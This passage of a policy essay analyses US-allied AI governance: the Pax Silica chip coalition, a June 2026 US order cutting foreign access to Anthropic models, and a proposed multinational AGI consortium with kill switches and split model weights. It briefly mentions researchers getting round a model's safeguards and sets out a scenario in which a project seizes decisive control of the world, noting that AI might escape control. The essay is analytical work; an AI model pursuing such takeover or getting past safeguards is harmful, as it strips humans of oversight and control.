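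The biggest expansion came at a summit in Washington in June 2026. Germany, the Netherlands, Greece, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama joined around then, bringing the total to 24, according to Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the American technology policy institute ITIF, lists 25 signatories by August. Lithuania's foreign minister announced in September that his country also planned to sign, according to Daily Baltic's *Budrys* (2026).

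Taiwan was only a "guest contributor" at the launch, along with Canada, the EU and the OECD, according to Chen, Wu and Gorin in *US Says Pax Silica May Add New Partners in Early 2026*. The EU has since become a full signatory. Neither Taiwan nor Canada was among the new members Tao named in June.

The EU's signature adds less than it might appear to. *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (European Commission, 2026) describes the declaration as a commitment to work with partners on AI and supply-chain security, but the Commission has confirmed that it is a political statement with no legal force. The Commission also has no power to order export controls on chips, and the Dutch government decides what ASML may sell. France has been openly hostile to the initiative, describing it as an attempt to "colonize Europe".

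Every other member signed the same non-binding text. Members get access to shared investments in AI projects, and the framework encourages them to coordinate their export controls. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) complained early on that the criteria for joining were unclear, the commitments were vague, and Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany were absent. Two of those three have now joined, but the declaration still contains no criteria for joining.

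At a retreat on 15 November 2026, ten of the members tried to make the commitments firmer by signing the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They agreed on a common way to identify sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and promised to protect them together. The State Department described the result as a working partnership with "a common baseline and a path to act on it", according to The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026).

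The scope extends beyond chips to software, materials, manufacturing know-how, ports, power systems and digital platforms. Five working groups will cover innovation policy, the adoption of advanced AI, supply-chain cooperation, secure industrial hubs, and technology security and resilience.

Yet the ten governments did not agree on a list of goods to control or set up binding joint restrictions on exports to China, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news report that drew on the Financial Times. COCOM, despite its faults, had an agreed list from the start. The news report adds that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within days, although some EU governments feared that such broad rules would limit their freedom to set their own technology policy.

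Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan was among the first ten signatories, so the declaration left out the chokepoints at ASML and TSMC. The United States can still apply its own rules to companies in both places, but it would be acting alone rather than through a joint decision by the coalition.

### Choosing a side

While Washington was recruiting members, it was also deciding how much loyalty to ask of them. At the June summit it had offered countries a second, looser text, the AI Opportunity Statement, which 35 states signed. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter warning all 35 that they could not also belong to China's rival AI framework. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the draft: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The letter was undated and did not name China, and Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it or whether the wording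 would change.

Kazakhstan prompted the letter. In June it became the first Central Asian country to join Pax Silica, and it then joined the Chinese framework. No other country is known to have joined both. Kazakhstan has large reserves of minerals that chipmakers need, and China has already used its near-monopolies in such minerals to retaliate in the tariff war, so Washington had a practical reason to worry about a supplier that belonged to both groups.

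Signing both the Pax Silica Declaration and the AI Opportunity Statement made sense for Kazakhstan. Neither binds it to anything, so it gave up nothing by keeping its options open. Governments will find it harder to refuse the other bloc if Washington offers in return only investment opportunities that may not appear.

The letter also fits poorly with admitting rivals later. A consortium hoping to admit China would benefit from members with good relations with both sides, who could carry messages and vouch for the terms. If Washington treats membership as a pledge against China, it will lose such members or lead them to hide their contacts with China.

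### Does any text commit members to build AI together?

Of these texts, the *Pax Silica Declaration* comes closest, in two sentences. In one, the signatories "encourage efforts to partner" on parts of the technology supply chain, such as frontier foundation models and compute. In the other, they promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. A government could satisfy the first by letting its companies buy services from OpenAI, and an American administration could satisfy the second by approving chip exports. The declaration does not mention shared models, pooled compute, financial contributions or votes.

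None of the five San Francisco working groups has the job of training a model, and the one on advanced AI deals with how industries use it. The declaration describes enforcement as cooperation on members' "respective policies", so each government keeps its own.

Signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, by contrast, commit themselves to policies that promote growth over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Forethought's proposed limit on members' own training runs is about as strict as AI regulation can get. Governments can change their minds, but the coalition has so far recruited them by promising fewer restrictions.

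Pax Silica is also not a group of democracies. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are ruled by unelected monarchs, and Kazakhstan is an authoritarian republic. They are members because they have money, energy or minerals. That is not unusual for a supply-chain coalition, and COCOM included Portugal when it was a dictatorship. It matters more for a joint laboratory, because the main argument for putting democracies in charge is that they are less likely to abuse superintelligence. If Qatar could vote on how to use it, the founders would struggle to justify excluding China because of its form of government.

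Even so, the coalition has much of what a smaller project would need. At least seven of Forethought's nine proposed founders belong to Pax Silica, and five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and South Korea) were among the ten that signed in San Francisco. Their officials now meet regularly to discuss chips, which could shorten later negotiations. The benefit is modest because these countries already had close ties.

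### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025, four days before the launch of Pax Silica, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. In January 2026 the Commerce Department wrote the change into its rules, replacing its presumption against such sales with a case-by-case review. The new rules required the chips to be tested in the United States and capped the number going to China at half the number sold to American customers.

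The administration argued that chip sales to China would keep developers there dependent on American hardware and software, take customers away from Huawei, earn money for the Treasury, and support American jobs. It said the United States would stay ahead because Nvidia's newer and more powerful chips would remain off limits. It also said earlier restrictions had mainly forced American companies to spend billions on weakened products that nobody wanted.

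This policy is coherent, and keeping a customer dependent can give the seller power. The argument about Huawei is weaker, at least for now, because Huawei makes too few chips to have filled most of the orders Nvidia was losing.

For the allies, though, the main problem is that Washington could decide without their consent. Under COCOM, a member that wanted to sell restricted goods had to ask the others, and any of them could refuse. Pax Silica has no such procedure, so the United States could relax the system's most important control while asking its partners to tighten theirs. In 2023 American companies complained that Dutch and Japanese competitors could sell goods that American firms could not, and a Dutch or Korean executive could now make a similar complaint about Nvidia.

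The decision doesn't seem to have put governments off joining, since Pax Silica grew from seven signatories to 25 in the following eight months. But signing requires almost nothing of a government, so the growth is poor evidence of members' discipline. A better test would come if Washington asked the Netherlands or South Korea to give up large, profitable sales to China. A partner in a joint laboratory would face the same problem with higher stakes, because a future American president could sell or withhold the laboratory's models just as freely unless the founding treaty prevented it.

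### What would have to be added

Each member would need legislation to stop unauthorised frontier training at home, and most would need wider powers over foreign buyers and over services their own citizens provide. The members would also need a treaty, or something equally hard to leave, to govern the project. Pax Silica has no draft of the legislation or of a governing agreement.

In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much Congress had approved or the department had spent. Even if fully funded, it would cover only about 1% of what Abecassis and colleagues expect a single leading training cluster to cost in 2028. The State Department also hopes to attract private investors and sovereign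 wealth funds. The Gulf members could afford far more, but they would probably want influence in return.

Partners in a laboratory would have to trust each other's engineers with model weights, so they would need common security rules for vetting people and protecting buildings and networks. Pax Silica's most practical security work so far concerns cargo. In August the State Department invited bids for a "Silicon Highway", an AI-based system that would check shipping records and cryptographic proofs of a shipment's identity, starting in Panama, with up to $50 million available. By mid-November Bureaucracy Times had found no confirmed winner. *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, reports that officials at the June summit also presented the Pax Pass, a platform to speed the movement of valuable AI products among members. Both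 systems could make smuggling harder, which a consortium would want, but neither would protect a data centre from spies.

The coalition would need a decision rule to run a frontier project. Pax Silica has no voting procedure, and requiring unanimity among 25 governments would make a laboratory as slow as the Wassenaar Arrangement. A frontier project might have to decide within days whether to halt a training run.

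Other bodies already do some of what the consortium would need to do. AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, comes closest on law and security. The three countries changed their export rules to help them build nuclear-powered submarines and other weapons together, and approved companies can now exchange most military technology without individual licences. All three also belong to the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands belong to neither group.

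The nearest model for funding and voting is the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which pools money from the EU and several dozen countries to buy supercomputers. Participating countries' votes on purchases depend on how much they contribute. EuroHPC's machines are small by the standards of frontier AI, and the United States is not a member.

For testing and incident reporting, governments could build on the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026. Nine states signed it, including France, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, along with nine companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to sharing information about serious incidents. The companies also promised to maintain ways of shutting down their models, including during training.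 These commitments are closer to the work of a joint laboratory than anything in Pax Silica, and Forethought suggests hiring two of the companies that signed.

But the US government did not sign in Paris, and only Japan and the United Kingdom signed in both Paris and San Francisco. The United States is connected to this work through an international network of government AI testing bodies, which it helped found in 2024 and which the Paris signatories want to strengthen.

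A consortium would therefore probably have to start with a small group of Pax Silica members willing to accept binding obligations, much like Forethought's nine. The other members would have helped enforce the chip controls without getting a vote in the project, and Kazakhstan's choice suggests that some of them would look for a better offer.

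## How would the US and its allies divide control?

Founders who agreed to build frontier AI together would still have to bargain over who decides what. Much would depend on each side's outside option, meaning what it would get if it walked away.

An ally might pay for a fallback that it hopes never to need, because having one can increase its share of a joint project. In an invented example, the joint project is worth 100, the United States could get 80 by going ahead alone, and its allies could get 5. Cooperation creates an extra 15, and if the two sides split it evenly, the United States ends up with 87.5 and the allies with 12.5. If the allies improve their own alternative from 5 to 15, their share of the joint project rises to 17.5, even though they never use the alternative. Control over superintelligence doesn't divide as neatly as money, so the example is only a simplification.

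### What each side brings

| Party | What it brings | What it has if talks fail |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The leading laboratories, most of the world's AI compute, chip design and private capital | Its companies carry on, still buying allied machines and memory |
| Netherlands and Germany | The only extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and the optics and lasers inside them | Chip-equipment sales, and AI bought from abroad |
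| South Korea | Two of the three big makers of high-bandwidth memory | Memory sales, and a modest AI industry |
| Japan | Chipmaking equipment, materials and capital | The same, with small laboratories of its own |
| United Kingdom | Researchers, Google DeepMind's London base and experience in testing frontier models | AI bought from abroad |
| Canada, Australia and New Zealand | Researchers, sites for data centres and intelligence ties | AI bought from abroad |

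If the US and its allies can't agree, the US can continue developing AI as it does now. An ally that walks away has to buy AI from the US after refusing to join it, or do without. None of the founders controls the factories that make most AI chips, because those are in Taiwan.

The allies' bargaining position looks stronger when compute is scarce. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) notes that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent computing capacity from xAI, a direct competitor. A lab that short of compute would value European sites and electricity if Europe could supply them quickly, but high energy prices and slow planning are obstacles.

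### Which threats would an ally carry out?

Forethought lists inducements and threats that might bring Washington into a joint project. The inducements are all believable. Besides sharing costs and securing chips, a multinational project might recruit American engineers who would refuse to work for a purely national one. Those engineers might also accept intrusive security more willingly. But Washington could buy much of what the allies offer through ordinary contracts.

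Allies could threaten to stop selling the United States chips or lithography machines, or to sell them to China instead. They could also threaten to bar their citizens from working on American projects, close their markets to American AI, or buy up chips and promise to use them only in an international project. Or they could build their own AI, then threaten to cut corners on safety or sell the model weights to China. The list also includes cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war, but only by "some countries", which probably don't include the Netherlands.

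Most of these governments depend on the United States for their defence. Japan and South Korea rely on American troops and nuclear weapons, and the European founders rely on them for much of what deters Russia. Washington has punished a defiant ally before. In 1986 it suspended its security guarantee to New Zealand, which had closed its ports to nuclear-armed ships. New Zealand could manage without the guarantee because it had no hostile neighbour, but South Korea could not.

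A Dutch refusal to ship lithography machines would also work slowly, mainly by limiting the growth of supply, because machines already installed in Taiwan would keep printing chips. Withdrawing ASML's maintenance engineers would hurt sooner, but Washington could respond at once because ASML builds its light sources in San Diego. South Korea could do damage faster by withholding high-bandwidth memory, since every leading AI chip needs it and the makers have no spare stock. Of the founders, South Korea would also suffer most from a break with Washington.

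Selling freely to China would have a similar downside. Allies are much more likely to take the milder step of delaying their agreement to the next American request, because delay is legal and deniable and doesn't put the alliance at risk. The US has made many such requests. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (Calcara and Meyers, 2026) describes American pressure on European governments to control parts from the German firms Zeiss and Trumpf and chemicals from BASF, in addition to the pressure over ASML's own machines. Each new request gives an ally a chance to ask for something in return.

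A threat to close part of the market is believable for the same reason. The European Union is unlikely to ban American AI, because its own companies use it, but governments could favour other suppliers in public contracts. A ban on working for American laboratories would be harder to enforce, because many of the researchers it would cover already live in the United States.

All of this would work better if the allies acted together, as Forethought recommends, but Washington would have a strong incentive to offer them separate deals. Calcara and Meyers find no unified EU position on China and say the American administration sees allies mainly as "export destinations". They also report that European leaders fear any part of American policy could change in a deal with Beijing, which makes it hard to know what a concession from Washington is worth.

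In response to doubts about these threats, Forethought argues, reasonably, that they needn't be very credible because its plan would require so little of the United States. But weak threats can win only minor concessions, and are unlikely to win the guarantees that would really constrain Washington, which are the ones the allies would need most.

### How the votes add up

Under Forethought's plan, the United States would hold 52% of the equity, the eight other founders 15% between them, countries in good standing 10%, and later buyers 23%. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States, with just over half the votes, could pass or block them alone.

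A member's share of the votes often differs from its power in this way, because a vote matters only if it can change the result. From 1958, the European Economic Community's Council of Ministers gave France, West Germany and Italy four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. Proposals from the Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass. The other five countries' votes always added up to an even number, never 11, so Luxembourg could never change the result even though it had 6% of the votes.

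Major decisions in Forethought's plan need two thirds of the votes. If all the equity votes, the nine founders together have 67%, a third of a percentage point more than they need. The eight founders other than the United States average just under 1.9% each, so if one with an average share refuses, the rest must find votes outside the group.

Washington could seek the 14.7 percentage points it needs from partners outside the founding group, so each ally is further from having a veto than it might seem. A Gulf state that bought 15 points would have as many votes as the eight other founders combined, and it and the United States could then outvote all of them.

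The result also depends on who holds the shares, since companies can buy equity but cannot vote. If companies buy the whole 23%, only 77 points carry votes, and the United States has 52 of them, or 67.5%. It then meets the two-thirds requirement alone. The 10% set aside for countries in good standing may not carry votes either if non-members hold it, since Forethought lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership.

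| Who votes | Voting equity | US share of votes | Extra points the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with governments buying the 23% | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Members only, with governments buying the 23% | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | None |

The organisation would sell the 23% in stages, and unsold shares carry no votes, so the United States would start with more than two thirds of the votes. Other governments would have to buy more than one point of equity to bring the US share of votes below two thirds, or more than 11 points if countries in good standing cannot vote. Until then, under the draft treaty's rule, the United States could choose the contractor, set limits on the AI's values and amend the treaty by itself.

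The remaining check is that six of the nine founders must consent to major decisions. Forethought's summary of the plan requires this, but its draft treaty leaves it out. Under this rule, any four founders could block a major decision, however little equity they own. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could together stop the five English-speaking founders, but the US would need to win over only one of the four to break the block.

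Forethought doesn't specify how the eight would split their 15%, but if they did so in proportion to GDP, New Zealand would get about 0.2%. Only countries that contribute more than 1% of the investment get a seat on the consortium's board, so New Zealand would have none and the Netherlands would be close to the cut-off.

Even the six-of-nine rule only lets the allies block decisions. They could prevent the release of a model they thought dangerous, but they couldn't force the release of one that Washington wanted to keep to itself, because no proposal can pass without US support. An ally worried about losing access would need a treaty that guaranteed it access to the models.

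### What would stop Washington from taking over?

Votes in the consortium matter only as long as the United States respects them. Forethought's three physical safeguards are meant to make it harder for a US government to seize the data centres once AGI exists.

The simplest safeguard is a set of kill switches that the leader of any of the nine founding states could use. If American troops took over a data centre, a prime minister in Ottawa or Tokyo could shut it down. But the host controls the building, the cables and the staff, so it could disconnect an ordinary switch before anyone used it. A better design would make the chips stop working unless they kept receiving new permission from abroad. The host would then have to defeat a lock built into the hardware, though American companies design most of that hardware.

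A switch is also dangerous if it is too easy to use. Forethought doesn't specify whether one leader acting alone could use it. If so, any founder could demand concessions by threatening to shut down the project, and a hacker who stole one government's codes could stop the project's computers. Requiring several leaders to agree would reduce that risk, but it would give the host more time before a shutdown.

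Split weights would protect the model itself. Engineers could let any six of the nine founders unlock it with a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It hides the encryption key as the value at x = 0 of a random curve:

f(x) = key + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Each founder gets one other point on the curve. Six points determine a curve of this kind exactly, so any six founders can work out the key. Five founders learn nothing about the key, because every possible key fits their points equally well. The United States would need five partners to unlock the model, but any six of its eight partners could unlock it without the United States.

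This protects a file in storage, but a model has to be unlocked to run. While chips train or use a model, they hold its weights in working memory, where someone with control of the building may be able to copy them. Some processors can keep data encrypted everywhere except inside the chip, but the allies would then have to trust the chip's American designer. So the protection is weakest just after a successful training run on American soil, which is when Forethought expects the temptation to be greatest. The engineers would also remember how they built the model, so a government that seized the laboratory could have them train another.

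If half of the project's compute were on allied territory, a US takeover would capture only the other half. The allies would keep enough to run the models, provided they could also unlock the weights. But American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and a government willing to seize an international data centre could probably use the companies' machines too. Allied sites would also still need American chips, repairs and software updates.

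Together the safeguards would make a takeover slower, more visible and harder. They might well deter an undecided American president, but I would be surprised if they stopped a determined one. Hardware safeguards alone couldn't, because the United States would supply most of the hardware and host the engineers.

### Britain and the atomic bomb

The United States once shared work on a decisive weapon, the atomic bomb, with Britain and then shut Britain out. In the summer of 1941 a British government committee concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible, and Britain passed its findings to Washington. That October Roosevelt suggested to Churchill that the two countries coordinate their work or even run it jointly. Britain believed it was ahead and responded coolly.

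Within a year the Americans had overtaken Britain. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill in July 1942 that Britain's early work was "a dwindling asset" and that it should seek a merger while it still had something to offer. In January 1943 the Americans limited what they shared to information Britain could use during the war. Britain considered building its own plants but could not spare the resources in wartime.

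Churchill and Roosevelt restored cooperation with the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. Besides the promises about using the bomb, each side agreed not to pass information to other countries without the other's consent. A joint committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian, would oversee the work. Because of its late start, Britain agreed to let the American president decide its share of the post-war industrial benefits. Its scientists then moved to the American laboratories, including Los Alamos. In September 1944 the two leaders agreed in writing that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both sides decided to end it.

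Roosevelt died the following April, and American officials couldn't find their copy of the 1944 agreement. Most members of Congress had never heard of the Quebec agreement. In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act, which barred the government from sharing atomic weapons information with any foreign country, including Britain.

The Americans had some reason to worry about secrecy. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had been passing the laboratory's work to the Soviet Union, although he was not arrested until 1950. A joint AI project with engineers from nine countries would face the same problem.

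Britain still had one form of leverage, a share in the control of uranium from the Belgian Congo. In January 1948 it let the United States take the Congo's output for two years and gave up its right to consent to the bomb's use. In return it got a limited exchange of technical information, which it found disappointing. Britain had meanwhile decided to build a bomb alone, and tested one in October 1952.

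Full cooperation returned only after Britain had tested hydrogen bombs in 1957 and the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In July 1958 Congress amended the law to allow exchanges with allies that had made "substantial progress" on their own weapons. Only Britain qualified, and it signed a defence agreement with the US the next day. Britain had been shut out for 12 years from a project it had helped to start, and it regained access by developing for itself the weapons technology that the US had refused to share.

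A consortium's founders could avoid one of Britain's mistakes by insisting on a public treaty approved by the Senate. That would help, but Congress can later pass a law that overrides the treaty inside the United States, which would leave the allies with a legal grievance but no access.

### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its most powerful model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations working on cyberdefence. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US Commerce Department sent a letter ordering the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so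 it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method could produce a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had exposed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

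The order was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs an export licence, with immediate effect and no public notice. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the order's legal basis uncertain. One rule the letter cited covers military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, yet the order also applied to Canadians and Germans. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

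The main legal question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Fable's users never see its weights or code, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could answer that users who ask a model enough questions can train an imitation of it on the answers. A company filed a lawsuit against the order on 23 June.

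The legal case is much stronger for model weights, which Rozenshtein calls the cleanest fit for export controls. A British or Japanese engineer in a joint laboratory would handle the weights directly, so a similar letter from Washington could lock out the consortium's own staff, with a stronger legal basis than it had against ordinary customers. Putting half the computers abroad would give the partners little protection if an American company ran them.

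The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) lists Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan and Italy among the allies affected. The order covered the citizens of all eight countries that Forethought wants as America's co-founders. It made no exception for Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, or for Canada, whose government had gained access to Mythos earlier that month (Rieger, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*, 2026).

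*'Wake-up call'* (Rennolds, 2026) collected angry reactions from European politicians across the spectrum. Al Carns, who had just resigned as Britain's armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". The European Commission was more restrained. Its spokesman said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*).

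When the G7 leaders met in France a few days later, they discussed giving a limited number of "trusted partners" access to the best American models (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*). At a closed lunch, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. The lunch produced nothing binding, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026).

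Washington relaxed the order in stages, starting with American organisations. On 26 June it let more than 100 "trusted" US companies and institutions use Mythos again, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company was still negotiating with the government over its international partners' access to Mythos. Anthropic had also trained a new filter against the Amazon method and promised American officials expanded early access to future models.

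Jacob Helberg, who leads Pax Silica, defended the restrictions, saying they were meant to protect allies' infrastructure as well as America's (Seth, 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*). That may be true. AI Frontiers also suggests that Washington may have wanted to block Fable for everyone and used export law because it was the tool available. The episode is therefore weak evidence that the United States would deliberately use AI to coerce its allies.

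The order is better evidence of how few people have to agree before the US cuts off its allies' access. Washington did so within hours. Other government departments did not review the order, and the official in charge of export controls told Congress that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026). An allied government that wanted to stop shipments of chipmaking equipment would have to weigh its exporters, its voters and its military alliance.

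The order also revealed a limit on American power, because American laboratories depend on foreign researchers. AI Frontiers compares keeping the ban in place to telling Anthropic to stop developing models. Allies may never forbid their citizens to work in the United States, but the order briefly showed the effect of losing some of them.

### Building without the United States

The allies' main alternative is the project that Abecassis and colleagues proposed in November 2025, in which mid-sized "bridge powers" would build frontier models together. Researchers would work at a few central sites, and data centres in several countries would share the computing. Members would contribute money, machines, data or staff, and could receive rights to the models in proportion. Appointed managers would run the project day to day so that it wouldn't have to wait for every government to agree.

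The blueprint compares the consortium with three other choices. Countries that buy closed models from abroad can lose access, as happened seven months after the blueprint appeared. Free models with published weights are harder to take away, but they lag behind the best models, and governments may stop their release once they become dangerous enough. Backing a national champion gives a country more control, but each country then pays separately for much the same infrastructure.

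Money is a serious obstacle, though perhaps not the worst one. A group of rich countries could afford the single training run and cluster whose cost the blueprint estimates for 2028, but a frontier laboratory also needs many experiments and constant replacements. The blueprint projects that the cost of a leading run will grow 2.4-fold a year, which would take it from $6.6 billion in 2028 to about $38 billion by 2030. That projection may be too low. Abecassis and colleagues note that Amodei expected runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion in 2026, while they estimated $1.1 billion.

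Private spending also shows the scale. AI Frontiers reports that Meta planned $125 billion of capital investment in 2026, more than Germany's whole defence budget, and still trailed OpenAI and Anthropic. The blueprint puts EU commitments to AI computing at a little over €20 billion, which would cover Anthropic's rent to xAI for about a year and a half.

The bridge powers start far behind the United States on compute. By the blueprint's count, the other G7 countries had 79,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, about 7% of the American figure in the same dataset. The blueprint expected five European "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, but the EU has since scaled down those plans, according to AI Frontiers. The blueprint argues that the partnership could partly make up for this with better algorithms and a focus on reliability, where it says companies are neglecting demand.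 DeepSeek and the French company Mistral have come fairly close to the frontier while spending less. Models that are close to the frontier would be good enough for many industrial uses, but not for a race that a lead of a few months might decide.

A worse problem is that the blueprint assumes, in its endnotes, continued access to advanced chips, most of which American companies sell. A project meant to protect its members from an American cutoff would therefore need American permission to grow. Chips already in allied data centres would keep working, so the bridge powers would benefit from buying early. They could also respond to an embargo by withholding memory chips or lithography machines, though this would carry risks to their security.

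In June 2026, Canada announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the big AI companies (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Also in 2026, Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha merged, and the European Commission proposed laws that aim to secure €120 billion of investment in chips by 2035 and triple data-centre capacity within five to seven years. DigiconAsia expected negotiations over the laws to take 18 to 24 months. None of these steps created or funded a joint frontier project.

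The allies also kept moving closer to Washington, roughly as one would expect given their weak alternative. Germany and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica around the time of the order, and the EU had signed by mid-July. Still, the bridge-power project could be useful before it reached the frontier. Its members would gain data centres, trained researchers and a model that Washington couldn't switch off, which would give them something to fall back on if the terms of a joint laboratory were poor. That fallback could also help them negotiate, and there is a precedent in Britain, which got its best terms from the United States after showing that it could manage on its own.

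## Why begin with allies instead of including China from the start?

The bargain between Washington and its allies leaves out China, whose reaction matters most because it is the only outsider that could seriously race the founders. Starting without it therefore needs a good reason. Forethought admits that the nine founding countries it proposes are unrepresentative and that the choice is unjust to most of the world's population. It defends the list as perhaps the only feasible way for any country besides the United States to have real influence over AGI.

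### What a small group gains

Nine governments can agree on a treaty sooner than 190 can, and speed matters because the founders have to be ahead before AGI arrives.

A small group can also keep secrets more easily. Every government that joins brings in more people who could leak the model weights, which Forethought counts as a drawback of its own project compared with a purely American one. If China were a founder, those people would include engineers from the country the other members most suspect of theft.

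Supporters of the consortium also want it to have a monopoly for a while. Without competitors, it could pause, develop peaceful uses of AI before military ones, and ban the most dangerous uses. But a project that included China would have a more complete monopoly, because its main competitor would be a member. The wish for a monopoly is therefore a reason for democracies to combine if China stays out, but not a reason to exclude China.

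Forethought worries that a project under the United Nations would concede too much to authoritarian governments and could stall in the Security Council, where China and Russia each have a veto. A coalition of democracies avoids both problems, but it has less legitimacy than a UN project. Forethought also acknowledges that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict.

### Could the first project become a world government?

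Concessions to autocracies would matter far more if the founders ended up governing everyone. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how that might happen, on the assumption that developers can make AI do what its controllers want:

1. Someone has to decide which values and instructions the AGI follows. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would also settle unclear cases and could change the rules. The board would then control the AGI and the later systems that the project builds with it.
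2. A large enough intelligence explosion turns AGI into superintelligence before anyone else catches up.
3. The project now has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources big enough to let it dominate the world completely. It might automate more than 99% of the economy, quickly build its own army, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence.
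4. From then on, the project decides what happens to the world. It could publish its models or hand them to political leaders, but only if it chose to.

Forethought calls this scenario speculative, and any of its steps could fail. The intelligence explosion might be slow, end early or depend on outside suppliers who could demand a share of control. Competitors might soon catch up, or the AI might escape everyone's control. Forethought takes the scenario seriously because it considers an intelligence explosion fairly likely and can't rule out a very fast one.

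A company is the least likely to end up as a world government, because its own government can watch it and take it over. A project run by one government is harder to stop, though other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking parts until they got the model weights. A consortium would be even harder to stop, because it would have more military power, could include the whole chip supply chain, and would face fewer adversaries. So a consortium makes world government more likely, but Forethought still prefers one because it thinks the result would be less likely to be a dictatorship.

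One reason is that each member fears domination by the others and will insist on checks and balances. Another is that few leaders of democracies want to become autocrats, so it is safer to require the consent of many leaders than of one. Suppose each of nine countries has a 10% chance of choosing a leader who would abuse the project. If those chances are independent and the countries have equal votes, the chance that such leaders hold a majority is about 1 in 1,100.

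But the votes in Forethought's plan are not equal. The United States decides ordinary matters alone, so the risk there stays at 10%. The other leaders protect the project only on major decisions, and only if the treaty requires six of the nine founders to consent. The chances aren't independent either, since authoritarian movements often spread across borders, as they did in Europe between the wars. Several democracies are still safer than one, but by much less than if the votes were equal and the chances independent.

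Even if many governments are safer than one, Forethought argues on practical grounds against including them all, because the United States would have to give up too much power. If supporters pushed hard for global democracy, it might go ahead alone.

It also argues that the moral gain would be fairly small. A system that represents 100 million people includes 100 million times as many people as a dictatorship. Going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion multiplies the number by only about ten. Most beings whose interests count are animals, digital minds or people not yet born, whom neither arrangement would represent.

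This way of counting gives equal value to each tenfold increase in the number of people represented, which few of the other seven billion people would accept. It also makes the eight allies look unimportant, because adding them to the United States only about doubles that number, when their real value is in making it less likely that a single ruler takes control.

Forethought argues, controversially, that global democracy might increase the risk of authoritarian rule. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of respondents approved of having a strong leader or the military run their country. In the countries most likely to join a multilateral AGI project, 31% approved.

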